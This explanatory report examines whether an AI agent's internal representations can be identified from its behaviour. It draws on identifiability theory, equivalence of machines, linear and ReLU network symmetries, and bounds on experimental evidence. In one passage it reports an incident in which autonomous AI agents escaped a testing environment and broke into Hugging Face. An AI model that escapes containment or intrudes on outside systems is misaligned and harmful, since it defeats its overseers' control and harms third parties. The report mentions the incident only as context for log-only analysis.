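# Can an AI agent's internal representations be identified from its behaviour alone?

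## What it means to identify a representation from behaviour

Behavioural identification is the attempt to work out what goes on inside a system from a record of what it does. Psychologists have done this with animals and people since the first half of the twentieth century, and researchers now apply the same methods to artificial neural networks. The analyst records an agent's choices, proposes several mathematical models of how the agent might be choosing, fits each model to the record, and concludes from the best one that the agent uses certain information about its surroundings. That conclusion is sometimes sound, but in other cases no number of recorded choices could support it.

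Here, an agent is a system that receives inputs and chooses actions, usually a trained neural network. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each input, or for each history of inputs if the agent has a memory. The policy completely describes the agent's behaviour but not how the agent produces it. The agent's representation is the internal state that the network computes from its input before acting, such as the activations (the numbers that one of its layers outputs). A feature is a property of the input, such as an object's colour, that the representation encodes and the agent's choices depend on.

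Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for a component inside the network, such as a neuron, and for the property of the input to which that component responds. In this report, "feature" always means the property, and the agent's choices must depend on it. This requirement matters because a network can carry information that it never uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore grades claims about features by the evidence they need, and ranks "this layer encodes the property" well below "changing the property inside the network changes what it does".

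### Why an analyst may have only behaviour

Many of the most capable AI models are closed, so outsiders can only send them inputs and read the outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call this black-box access and say companies are reluctant to allow more because of trade secrets and the privacy of the data involved. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

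An analyst studying an agent outside the lab may have only a log of its actions, which is less useful than black-box access because the analyst cannot give the agent a new input and see what happens. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attacker's log of more than 17,000 events and states that the company did not know which model was behind them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recounts that OpenAI, whose agents had escaped a testing environment, came forward five days later as the responsible party. Even then, Goyal and colleagues note, the three outside researchers who investigated could not query the main model involved.

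### The colour-or-shape agent

From here on, this report uses the example of an agent that sees two objects and picks one. One object is red and the other blue, and one is a circle and the other a square. The agent may choose by colour, favouring red, or by shape, favouring circles. Either way, it picks the favoured object with probability 0.8.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents much like this to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then replaced the line with a red line and a yellow gem. An agent heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time because it lay on the way. This made the agents' behaviour noisy, so the researchers counted an 80% rate of picking up an object first as a full preference for it.

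### Fitting a model to choices

A candidate is one model of the agent that the analyst considers. It has two parts. The first assigns an internal value to each option, and the second, the choice rule, turns those values into action probabilities. The usual choice rule is the softmax, which Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, set out as part of a guide to modelling practice. With K options, where option k has value V(k), the probability of choosing k is

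p(k) = exp(β·V(k)) / [exp(β·V(1)) + … + exp(β·V(K))]

The noise parameter β, known as the inverse temperature, controls how closely the agent's choices follow its values. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that it takes the option with the highest value approaches 1. If the favoured object in the example has a value of 1 and the other a value of 0, the agent chooses the favoured object with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1), which equals 0.8 when β is ln 4, about 1.39.

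Behavioural fitting means adjusting parameters such as β so that the candidate predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. The standard measure of success is the likelihood, the probability that the candidate assigns to the whole record. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, a primer for neuroscientists, explains it with coin tosses: three heads in a row have probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Over hundreds of choices such a product becomes too small for a computer to handle precisely, so analysts take logarithms and add:

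log-likelihood = log p(c₁) + log p(c₂) + … + log p(c_T)

Here c_t is the choice on trial t, and p(c_t) is the probability the candidate assigned to it, using only information available up to that trial. Log-likelihoods of choices are negative or zero, and values closer to zero are better.

Suppose the agent picks the favoured object on 80 trials out of 100. With β at 1.39, the log-likelihood is 80·ln 0.8 + 20·ln 0.2, or about −50.0. A candidate that chooses at random scores 100·ln 0.5, or about −69.3. The fit therefore shows that the agent is not choosing at random.

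### Records in which colour and shape always agree

If the red object was also the circle on every one of those trials, both candidates give the red circle a probability of 0.8, the colour candidate because it is red and the shape candidate because it is a circle. Both therefore score −50.0. With 10,000 trials in the same proportions, both score about −5,004. Fitting β separately for each candidate still leaves their scores equal, because the best-fitting value is 1.39 for both.

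Every mixture of the colour and shape candidates fits the record as well as either one alone. Such a mixture adds a value of w for being red and 1 − w for being a circle, where w is between 0 and 1. A red circle is then worth w + (1 − w) = 1 whatever w is, and a blue square is worth 0.

Systems that behave identically in every allowed test are observationally equivalent. For choices, *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) defines two structures as equivalent when they induce the same probability distribution over sequences of actions. The colour and shape candidates meet that condition as long as the tests include only red circles and blue squares. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) attributes the problem to the set of models and the set of tests, so enlarging the dataset does not solve it.

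A conflict trial, a test on which two candidates predict different choices, can tell them apart. If the agent must choose between a red square and a blue circle, for example, the colour candidate gives the red square a probability of 0.8, while the shape candidate gives it 0.2. One such trial is weak evidence, because a shape-user will still pick the red square one time in five, but repeated trials will separate the two candidates' scores. An analyst with query access can arrange these trials, while one with only a log has to hope that some occurred.

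### Four meanings of "identified"

In statistics, something is identifiable if unlimited data of a stated kind, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. For an agent's representation that leaves open what "it" is, and researchers who write that they have identified a representation may mean any of the following:

1. The exact activations: the numbers the layer puts out for each input.
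2. The representation up to a transformation: the activations, give or take some permitted change such as a rotation.
3. The distinctions that matter: which differences between inputs make a difference to the agent's choices.
4. The best supplied candidate: which model, out of the set the analyst wrote down, predicts the choices best.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) applies the mathematical phrase "up to" to networks produced by repeated training runs. The representation is identifiable up to a group of transformations if, for any two runs that reach the lowest possible loss, some transformation in the group turns one network's representation into the other's. The definition allows a small error, ε, because an exact match is unrealistic in practice. Identifiability up to a wider group is a weaker claim. For example,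 general linear transformations can stretch the distances between the representation's responses to different inputs, while rotations preserve them.

The four questions can have different answers for the same agent. For example, an agent that chooses by colour might have a layer that holds two numbers. The first is +1 if the red object is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and the second encodes the circle's side in the same way. The output stage multiplies the first number by 1.39 and ignores the second. Suppose the analyst can observe an unlimited number of the agent's choices, including choices on conflict trials.

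The analyst cannot recover the exact activations from the choices. Rotating the pair of numbers by any angle, and the output weights to match, leaves every choice probability unchanged. Stretching the numbers also works if the weights compensate. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) applied compensated changes of this kind to a trained digit classifier, whose predictions stayed identical while the similarities between its hidden states changed substantially. The analyst cannot recover the layer up to a reversible transformation either, because a second agent could lack the number for shape and make exactly the same choices, and no such transformation turns a layer with two independent numbers into a layer with one. The choices do show that colour matters and shape does not. If the analyst supplied a colour candidate and a shape candidate, the colour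 candidate would fit the choices better.

Information that a network represents but uses little or not at all is a practical worry. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence that trained networks represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones, so the most prominent property in a layer may not be the one that drives the agent's choices.

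The distinctions that matter can differ from the best supplied candidate, even though the two coincide in the tidy example. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested 100 maze agents that differed only in the random seed used in training. Most went for the yellow gem over the red line, which looks like a preference for colour. When the researchers swapped the red line for a green one, many agents chose the line, which looks like a preference for shape. The researchers' explanation involves neither colour nor shape as a human would understand them. The agents received images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent that had learned to find its goal in the green channel would respond to a green line, but a pure red line on a black background would not appear in that channel.

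The evidence for this account is good but incomplete. With black backgrounds, an agent's preference for green lines over red ones explained 56% of the variation in its preference for the gem over the red line. This relationship was weaker than the researchers had expected, and at least one agent may have learned the shape. Still, an analyst who tested only the green line and considered only "colour" and "shape" would have concluded that many of these agents used shape, which was the better of the two explanations but quite possibly wrong.

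The best-fitting model may not be the one that produced the behaviour, even when the true model is among the candidates. Avitan and Golan (2025) found this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* by simulating choices from known neural networks. Analysts check for this error by simulating data from each candidate and counting how often every candidate fits that data best. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix.

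### Two opposed intuitions

People come to this subject with one of two convictions, and there is a respectable case for each.

Behaviour is good evidence about representation because an agent can act only on distinctions it has registered. In *Cognitive maps and schizophrenia*, Nour, Liu and colleagues (2024) write that "Representation can be inferred from behaviour precisely because representation constrains behaviour." They give the example of the psychologist Edward Tolman, whose rats appeared to learn the layout of a maze without any reward and to use that knowledge later. If removing a barrier opens a shortcut, an animal with an internal map can replan at once, while one that stored only a value for each action in each place would have to discover the shortcut by trial and error. Tolman inferred maps from behaviour of this kind, and from the 1970s onwards, recordings from the hippocampal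 region of rodents' brains showed activity that corresponded closely to what psychologists had proposed.

The opposite view rests on the observation that many mechanisms can do the same job. Williams and colleagues report this as a common motive for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies networks from the inside, because success at a task does not show which of the possible algorithms a network is running. The same objection applies to Tolman's argument. A table that listed an action for every possible history of experience could reproduce the choices of any animal using a map, even around barriers. Ruling out the table requires an assumption about how much an animal can store and how it learns, and that assumption cannot be derived from the observed choices.

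*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks with the same behaviour can have different internal representations. It uses small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so the finished image shows a network's behaviour on every input it can receive. The paper compares a network produced by an open-ended evolutionary search with one trained by gradient descent, the standard method, to draw the same picture of a skull. The images matched, but the evolved network came close to building the picture from separate, reusable parts, while the trained one split the same information into disconnected and entangled pieces. This is a toy case, but even a complete record of behaviour would not reveal which network was which.

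Equal accuracy is a much looser condition than equal behaviour. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained 20 pairs of small image classifiers from identical starting weights, gave the two members of each pair their first two tasks in opposite orders, and then trained both on the same final data. In sixteen pairs, the two members ended up within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy but had measurably different internal representations. They also disagreed on about 3% of individual test images, so an analyst who compared enough of their outputs could have told them apart.

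Williams and colleagues also argue against dismissing behavioural evidence. They recommend testing edge cases and patterns of breakdown, where different algorithms behave differently. They consider a benchmark score a poor substitute for such tests.

Much of the disagreement is about what "identified" means. Tolman inferred which distinctions an animal can act on. The skull networks have different activations, but their outputs depend on the same distinctions because they give the same output for every input. It is harder to settle whether behaviour can identify a representation up to a transformation. That depends on what the analyst may assume about how the network is built and trained, and Nelson and colleagues show that behaviour can reveal much about the representation under some quite mild assumptions.

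## What an input-output function does and does not fix about a network's internals

Before fitting any model, an analyst should check whether behaviour could settle the claim. This check requires no data, only a statement of which tests are allowed and which rival systems are possible. Mathematicians and psychologists worked out its basic form decades before anyone applied it to trained neural networks.

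### Machines that no experiment can tell apart

Edward F. Moore's 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines" analyses what someone can learn about a device by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. The device has a finite number of internal states. Each state displays an output, and each input moves the device to a new state. According to Calude, Mills and Mills, Moore defined two states as indistinguishable if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Two machines can also be indistinguishable, even if one has two states and the other has twenty, most of them duplicates.

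Removing the duplicates does not remove the problem. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* states a theorem of Moore's that there is a machine in which every pair of states is distinguishable, yet no experiment can determine which state it started in. The four-state machine that Calude and colleagues use as an illustration shows how this can happen. State 4 displays a 1 and the other states display a 0. The inputs move the machine as follows:

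- From state 1, input 0 leads to state 4 and input 1 leads to state 3.
- From state 2, input 0 leads to state 1 and input 1 leads to state 3.
- From state 3, either input leads to state 4.
- From state 4, either input leads to state 2.

Suppose the machine displays a 0 at the start, so it must be in state 1, 2 or 3. If the analyst's first input is 0, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, and no later output can show which of the two the machine started in. If the first input is 1, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3, and those two can no longer be told apart. Each first input erases a distinction that the other would have revealed. An analyst with two copies of the machine in the same starting state could try a different input on each and work out what that state was. What an analyst can learn about an agent with memory therefore depends on whether they can restart it from the same point or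 have only the log of a single run.

The agent's possible size also matters. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can decipher every machine of this general kind when the number of states is unknown, even if the machine always starts from the same state. After any finite experiment, a larger machine could have given the same outputs but differ on the next one. The same entry adds that experimenters can still decipher a large share of such machines. A limit on the number of states rules out the larger machines, but that limit has to come from something other than the record of behaviour.

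### Anderson's mimicry argument

Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the 1970s when they debated mental imagery. Some held that people store visual images in a picture-like form, while others held that people store abstract propositions, which are statements about the parts of a scene and how they relate. John R. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural data could not decide between these views. A representation yields no predictions until someone specifies the processes that operate on it, so an experiment always tests a representation and a process together. If the representation changes, a compensating change in the process can keep the behaviour the same.

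The proof uses three functions. An encoding function E turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, a function T transforms one internal representation into another, and a decoding function D turns the result into a response. The response is therefore D(T(E(S))). Now suppose that a rival theory uses a different internal format, and that f translates each representation in the first format into exactly one in the second, while f⁻¹ translates back. The rival theory can use these functions:

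E′ = f∘E  T′ = f∘T∘f⁻¹  D′ = D∘f⁻¹

The symbol ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. Running the rival's three steps in order gives D∘f⁻¹∘f∘T∘f⁻¹∘f∘E. Each f⁻¹ cancels the f beside it, which leaves D∘T∘E, so the two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. The rival must represent any two stimuli differently if the first theory does, a condition Anderson calls preservation of internal distinctions.

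Anderson analysed an experiment in which people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or mirror-reversed. In the imagery model, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored copy. In the propositional model, the mind holds a list of line segments and angles and changes the number for the letter's orientation in equally small steps. Both models give the same answers after the same number of steps, so they predict the same response times.

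The general proof matches response times only by assuming that the rival model can run fast enough to translate back and forth within each step. Anderson acknowledged this and pointed out that a simpler process usually existed in practice, as in the letter example. He also denied that his result made theories untestable, because evidence against one model counts against every model equivalent to it. He thought that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice of models, and that physiological data could settle the question.

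Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. One of the five fallacies he listed was assuming that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories. This objection is strong when one theory discards information that the other keeps. For example, no invertible translation exists between an agent that registers only colour and one that registers only shape, and conflict trials can tell them apart.

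Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading critic of the picture theory, also rejected Anderson's conclusion. In a later talk in *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) distinguished weak equivalence, in which two systems produce the same outputs from the same inputs, from strong equivalence, in which they also go through the same steps. He argued that psychologists already use evidence about the steps. If two theories predicted the same response times, but one calculated them from an equation and the other derived them from the number of operations performed, psychologists would prefer the second. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* reports that Pylyshyn called the main evidence of this kind "relative complexity evidence".

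Pylyshyn's argument gives an analyst a reason to prefer one model over another, but it does not refute the theorem, which concerns only predictions. The argument is also less useful for many neural networks than for people. A standard feed-forward network, in which information passes through each layer once, performs the same number of operations on every input, so an analyst cannot use its response time to tell which inputs were harder.

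### The same freedom in a two-layer network

In a simple neural network, Anderson's translation function becomes a matrix. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. The first matrix, W₁, turns the input x into a hidden state h = W₁x, and the second, W₂, turns h into the output y = W₂W₁x.

Take any invertible matrix Q. Replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The new output is

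W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

which is the old output for every possible input. The hidden state, however, has changed from h to Qh.

A two-by-two example shows how much a network's internals can vary while its outputs stay the same. Suppose an agent receives input A = (1, 0) or B = (0, 1) and should output a value for each of two actions, (2, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. All four networks below do this exactly. Semicolons separate the rows of each matrix, and the dot product measures how similar the hidden states for A and B are.

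| Version | W₁ | W₂ | Hidden state for A | Hidden state for B | Dot product | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | [1 0; 0 1] | [2 0; 0 1] | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 7 |
| Sheared | [1 1; 0 1] | [2 −2; 0 1] | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 12 |
| Rotated | [0 −1; 1 0] | [0 2; −1 0] | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | 7 |
| Minimum-norm | [√2 0; 0 1] | [√2 0; 0 1] | (√2, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 6 |

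The sheared version uses Q = [1 1; 0 1]. For input B its hidden state is (1, 1), and its second layer computes 2·1 − 2·1 = 0 for the first action and 1 for the second, as required. The hidden states for A and B are at right angles in the original network but 45 degrees apart in the sheared one. Replacing the top-right 1 in Q with a 3 would reduce the angle to about 18 degrees. An analyst inspecting the hidden states might conclude that one network represents A and B as unrelated and another represents them as near-duplicates, although no behavioural test could tell the networks apart.

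A rotation changes every individual activation but preserves the distances and angles between hidden states, which make up the representational geometry. If H is the matrix whose columns are the hidden states for all the inputs, the dot products between them are HᵀH, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Multiplying the hidden states by a matrix Q changes these dot products to HᵀQᵀQH. They stay the same for every H only if QᵀQ is the identity matrix, which means that Q is a rotation or a reflection.

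### When the geometry is fixed

Braun and colleagues divided the networks that solve a given task into four nested or overlapping types, according to what else they minimise:

- A general linear solution is any pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible error on the training data.
- A least-squares solution also keeps the overall function W₂W₁ as small as possible, so it does not respond to directions in the input that never occurred in training.
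- A minimum representation-norm solution minimises the squared hidden activity on the training inputs plus the squared weights of the second layer.
- A minimum weight-norm solution minimises the sum of all the squared weights.

Solutions of the first two types allow almost any hidden layer. The researchers demonstrated this on a task where a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose a solution in which the items' hidden states, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. The network still gave the right answers. The similarities between its hidden states had a clear structure, but that structure came from the elephant and was unrelated to the hierarchy.

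The two minimum-norm types rule out stretching and shearing. Consider a single path through the example network, with weights a and b whose product must be 2. Setting a = 1 and b = 2 gives squared weights of 1 + 4 = 5, while setting both to √2 gives 2 + 2 = 4, the lowest possible total. Stretching one layer and shrinking the other from that point raises the total. Shearing raises it even more, because it adds first-layer weights whose effect the second layer has to cancel. Rotations leave the sum of squares unchanged, so they are the only freedom that remains.

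An analyst who knows that the network has minimum weight norm can therefore calculate the geometry of its hidden layer from its output values. In the example, the hidden states for A and B have squared lengths of 2 and 1 and are at right angles. But the analyst must know which norm is at its minimum. For the hierarchy task, minimising the representation norm gave similarities that followed the hierarchy, while minimising the weight norm gave a mixture of the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs. The two solutions coincide when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

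Trained networks might end up at such solutions because small weights make them more robust, and here the type of noise matters. Braun and colleagues derived the expected error when random noise disturbs the input. Noise with variance σ² adds a term

(σ²/2)·‖W₂W₁‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This depends only on the product of the two layers, which is the function itself. Robustness to input noise therefore favours least-squares solutions, including the elephant-shaped ones. An analyst can test an agent's robustness to input noise by disturbing its inputs, but the result reveals nothing about its hidden geometry. Nor does good performance on new data, since the researchers proved that solutions with arbitrary hidden layers can generalise as well as any others.

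Noise in the weights has a different effect. Small random changes to W₂ do damage in proportion to the squared hidden activity, and small random changes to W₁ do damage in proportion to the squared weights in W₂. With the noise in the two layers suitably scaled, the added error is proportional to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains the training inputs. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this, so robustness to noise in the weights does fix the geometry up to rotation. In the example above the sum is 12 for the sheared network and 6 for the minimum-norm one. Unfortunately for the behavioural analyst, testing this kind of robustness means altering the weights. Without that access, the analyst needs to know something about how the network was trained, such as whether the developers penalised large weights, and even then has to assume that training came close to the minimum.

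The theory covers only linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a network that recognises handwritten digits. It has 1,024 hidden units that use the rectified linear function (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. They optimised the weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants, while the network assigned every training image to the same class as before. This preserved only the labels, but changes that preserved the network's outputs exactly could also destroy the similarity structure that training had produced.

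### The cost of a claim in trials

Many claims about a network's internals are about how it computes rather than the geometry of one layer. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test of whether an experiment can establish such a claim. It begins with two small systems that behave identically.

The first system is a recurrent network of four on/off units, meaning that the units feed back into one another. At each step, every unit reads the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The four units do this correctly with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The second system is a feed-forward chain in which each unit after the first copies the one before it and is correct with probability 0.697. The experimenter sets the first unit, waits two steps and reads one output unit.

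The outputs match because most of the recurrent network's activity cancels out. After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 each contain the original state of unit 1 combined with the states of two others. When unit 1 combines these three at the second step, the original states of units 2, 3 and 4 each appear twice and cancel, while unit 1's original state appears three times and remains. The network therefore passes on its input with some noise. If a unit is correct with probability p, its reliability above chance is 2p − 1, and these values multiply. The product is 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70, or about 0.155, for the recurrent network and 0.394 × 0.394, also about 0.155, for two copies along the chain. The output therefore equals the input about 58% of the time in both systems.

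The systems are quite different internally. When He and colleagues measured their integrated information, which one theory of consciousness uses to measure how far a system works as a single whole, they found 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. They also proved that every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart with zero integrated information and the same input-output behaviour at any chosen delay. The match depends on that delay, so a different measurement can distinguish the two systems.

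To express how much an experiment can reveal, the researchers define an information distance, D*. Take a claim that is true of a mechanism θ, and consider every alternative mechanism θ′ for which the claim is false. Then

D*(θ) = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ · KL(Pₐ under θ ‖ Pₐ under θ′) ]

Here a is an action available to the experimenter, such as presenting a particular input, wₐ is the share of trials spent on it, and Pₐ is the probability distribution of its results. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount one trial adds to the log-likelihood ratio favouring θ over θ′. D* is therefore the average evidence per trial against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials optimally. Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, because the alternatives may get ever closer to θ without any one of them being closest.

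Suppose the analyst wants a procedure that asserts a false claim with probability at most α. If the procedure is sure to assert the claim when it is true, the average number of trials it needs is at least

log(1/α) / D*

The evidence has to reach odds of 1/α to 1, and each trial adds at most D* on average to the logarithm of those odds. For α = 0.05, the logarithm has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0.

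For example, suppose the colour-or-shape agent uses colour, and the only alternative is an agent that uses shape. On a conflict trial, the colour agent picks the red object with probability 0.8 and the shape agent picks it with probability 0.2, so the evidence per trial is 0.8·ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83. The analyst needs at least 3.0/0.83, or about 3.6, conflict trials on average. If the analyst has only a log where one trial in a hundred is a conflict trial, the evidence per trial falls to 0.0083 and the minimum rises to about 360 trials. If the log contains no conflict trials, the evidence per trial is zero.

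When D* is zero because an alternative behaves identically to the true mechanism, more trials cannot help. The claim is false for the alternative, so the procedure must assert it with probability at most α when the alternative produces the data. The true mechanism produces data with the same probabilities, so the procedure also asserts the claim with probability at most α when the true mechanism produces the data, however many trials it runs. This limit applies to an analyst who tries to show that the recurrent network is integrated by setting its input and reading its output after two steps.

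Recording a network's interior units can quickly provide evidence that it is recurrent. He and colleagues calculated that, with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. But when one of the four units went unrecorded, networks whose integrated information differed by up to 1.13 bits could produce identical recordings of a single step.

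An experiment can be impractical even when D* is positive. Integrated information jumps at certain boundaries between mechanisms, so a claim about it can hold by a wide margin even for a network very close to a boundary. Near one such boundary, the information distance shrank with the square of the network's distance from the boundary. Among 5,241 true claims about randomly generated networks, the experimental effort required at the 99th percentile was 880 times the median, even though every claim held by more than 0.12 bits.

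The same paper contains evidence that language models can perform similarly with different internal arrangements. The researchers examined ten training runs of the small language model Pythia-160m that differed only in random seed. The task was to complete a sentence with the name that had not been repeated, and the ten models were 91% to 99% accurate. For each model, the researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, that carried the answer. They counted a set as carrying it if transplanting the heads' outputs from another prompt switched the answer more than 90% of the time. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three, while the smallest set they found in the last run had five. As with Mutlu's image classifiers, finer tests than accuracy would distinguish these models, but an analyst would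 still need a way to infer the number of heads from those differences.

### Recovering a ReLU network from its outputs

The linear examples may be too pessimistic, because a nonlinearity removes most of the freedom that Q provides. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit sets negative values to zero. If Q mixes the units before this happens, a later matrix generally can't undo the mixing, because the network has discarded different information than it would have without Q. According to Braun and colleagues, the main changes that still leave the outputs the same are reordering the units in a layer, and multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

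A network's input-output function can reveal a hidden unit's threshold and overall effect, but not how that effect is divided between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. For example, suppose a network with one input x and one hidden unit computes 3·max(0, 2x − 4). Its output is flat until x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6, so an analyst who varies x can find the threshold and the slope. But 6·max(0, x − 2) gives the same output for every x, so the analyst cannot tell whether the incoming and outgoing weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6.

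Several theorems extend this to larger networks. Héctor Sussmann showed in 1992 that if a network has one hidden layer of smooth S-shaped (tanh) units and none are redundant, its input-output function determines its weights up to reordering units and flipping signs. Charles Fefferman proved a similar result in 1994 for deeper networks of this type, under conditions that almost all weights satisfy. In 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used queries to find the boundaries where a ReLU network's output bends, then worked out each unit's layer from how those boundaries themselves bend where they meet. This method recovers many deep ReLU networks up to reordering and scaling. Nicholas Carlini, Adi Shamir and others later extended this kind of extraction to systems that return only a class label.

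To apply these results, an analyst must know the type of network, be able to choose inputs freely, and usually be able to read outputs precisely enough to locate small bends in the function. An ordinary record of an agent's choices does not meet these requirements. If the agent returns only sampled actions, the analyst would have to repeat each test many times to estimate the action probabilities that precisely.

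The network must also have no idle or duplicated parts. Braun and colleagues show that adding a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero leaves the output unchanged whatever that unit responds to, and so does duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Enough such units can give the hidden layer almost any pattern of similarities between hidden states. Even without them, recovering the network up to scaling doesn't determine the geometry of its hidden states, because multiplying one unit's activity by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 would leave the output unchanged but make that unit dominate every comparison between those states.

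### Softmax models and linear maps

For the final hidden layer of many classifiers and language models, the analyst does not need to recover the weights one by one. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that calculate the probability of an output y given an input x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all the available outputs y′. Here f(x) is the final representation, a list of M numbers, and g(y) is a list of M weights for output y. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next token, a word or piece of a word. The researchers show that GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT fit this form, as do ordinary deep classifiers.

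The proof is short. Dividing the probability of output a by that of output b cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

ln [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b))

Choose M pairs of outputs and put their difference vectors g(a) − g(b) into the columns of a square matrix L. The M log-ratios for an input are then Lᵀf(x). If two models always give the same probabilities, they must have the same log-ratios, so

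L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x)

If both matrices are invertible, then f₁(x) = A·f₂(x), where A = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀ is the same for every input. Equal behaviour therefore means that the two final representations are the same up to a linear map.

The requirement that the matrices be invertible is called the diversity condition. It means that the outputs must differ in enough ways to reveal every direction in the representation, so the representation cannot hold information that the output stage ignores. A classifier with M numbers in its final layer needs at least M + 1 classes. The agent in the previous section had two numbers in its layer, one for colour and one for shape, so it would need at least three possible choices. It had only two, which is why its choices could not reveal the number for shape. Language models have far more outputs. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000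 tokens and has 768 numbers in its final representation.

A linear map can still shear and stretch, so this result does not fix the representational geometry, but it does fix many of the properties that researchers look for. If a linear formula can read an object's colour from one model's final representation, another linear formula can read it from the other's. Parallel directions also stay parallel. For example, if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, the same is true in the other. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024), which gives this example, describes which next-token predictors have equal output distributions without relying on the diversity condition. It proves that, under suitable conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them.

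Both results assume that the two models have the stated form and give exactly the same probabilities. They concern only the final representation, so earlier layers may differ in other ways. In practice, Roeder and colleagues found that representations from separate training runs came closer to matching up to a linear map as the datasets and networks grew and as training progressed.

Nearly equal behaviour constrains an agent's representations much less than exactly equal behaviour does. Suppose an agent's final representation has a second number that affects the log-odds of its choice by only 0.01 per unit, and that the other influences on the choice happen to balance. Changing that number from +1 to −1 is a substantial change in the representation, but it moves the probability of the choice only from 0.5025 to 0.4975. By the formula above, the evidence per trial is about 0.00005, so telling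 these two cases apart would take about 60,000 trials on average at α = 0.05. Beatrix Nielsen, Emanuele Marconato and colleagues proved in 2025 that models can have dissimilar representations even when their output distributions are very close by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They also defined a different distance between distributions for which closeness does guarantee similar representations, so what an analyst can infer from a close fit depends on the measure used.

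Similar questions arise about an agent's model of its environment and its reward function. A sufficiently capable policy can reveal the environment's dynamics, but behaviour is often consistent with more than one reward function.

### Why richer tasks constrain representations more

The diversity condition shows one way a larger set of outputs helps. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make a more general argument about tasks. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the correct answer, and representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input.

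Suppose the task is to say which side the red object is on. A layer that holds only colour and a layer that holds both colour and shape are functionally similar for this task, since shape is irrelevant to the answer. If the task is instead to name both the colour and the shape of the object on the left, the two layers are no longer functionally similar, because the first lacks the shape information the task requires.

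In general, if two representations are functionally similar for a detailed task, they are also functionally similar for any simpler task whose answer can be worked out from the detailed one, but the reverse does not hold. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the input itself, and for that task functional and representational similarity are the same. This similarity concerns the information in the two representations, and its arrangement can still differ unless the analyst restricts the kind of map allowed between them. For example, two representations may count as different if only rotations are allowed but equivalent if any linear map is allowed.

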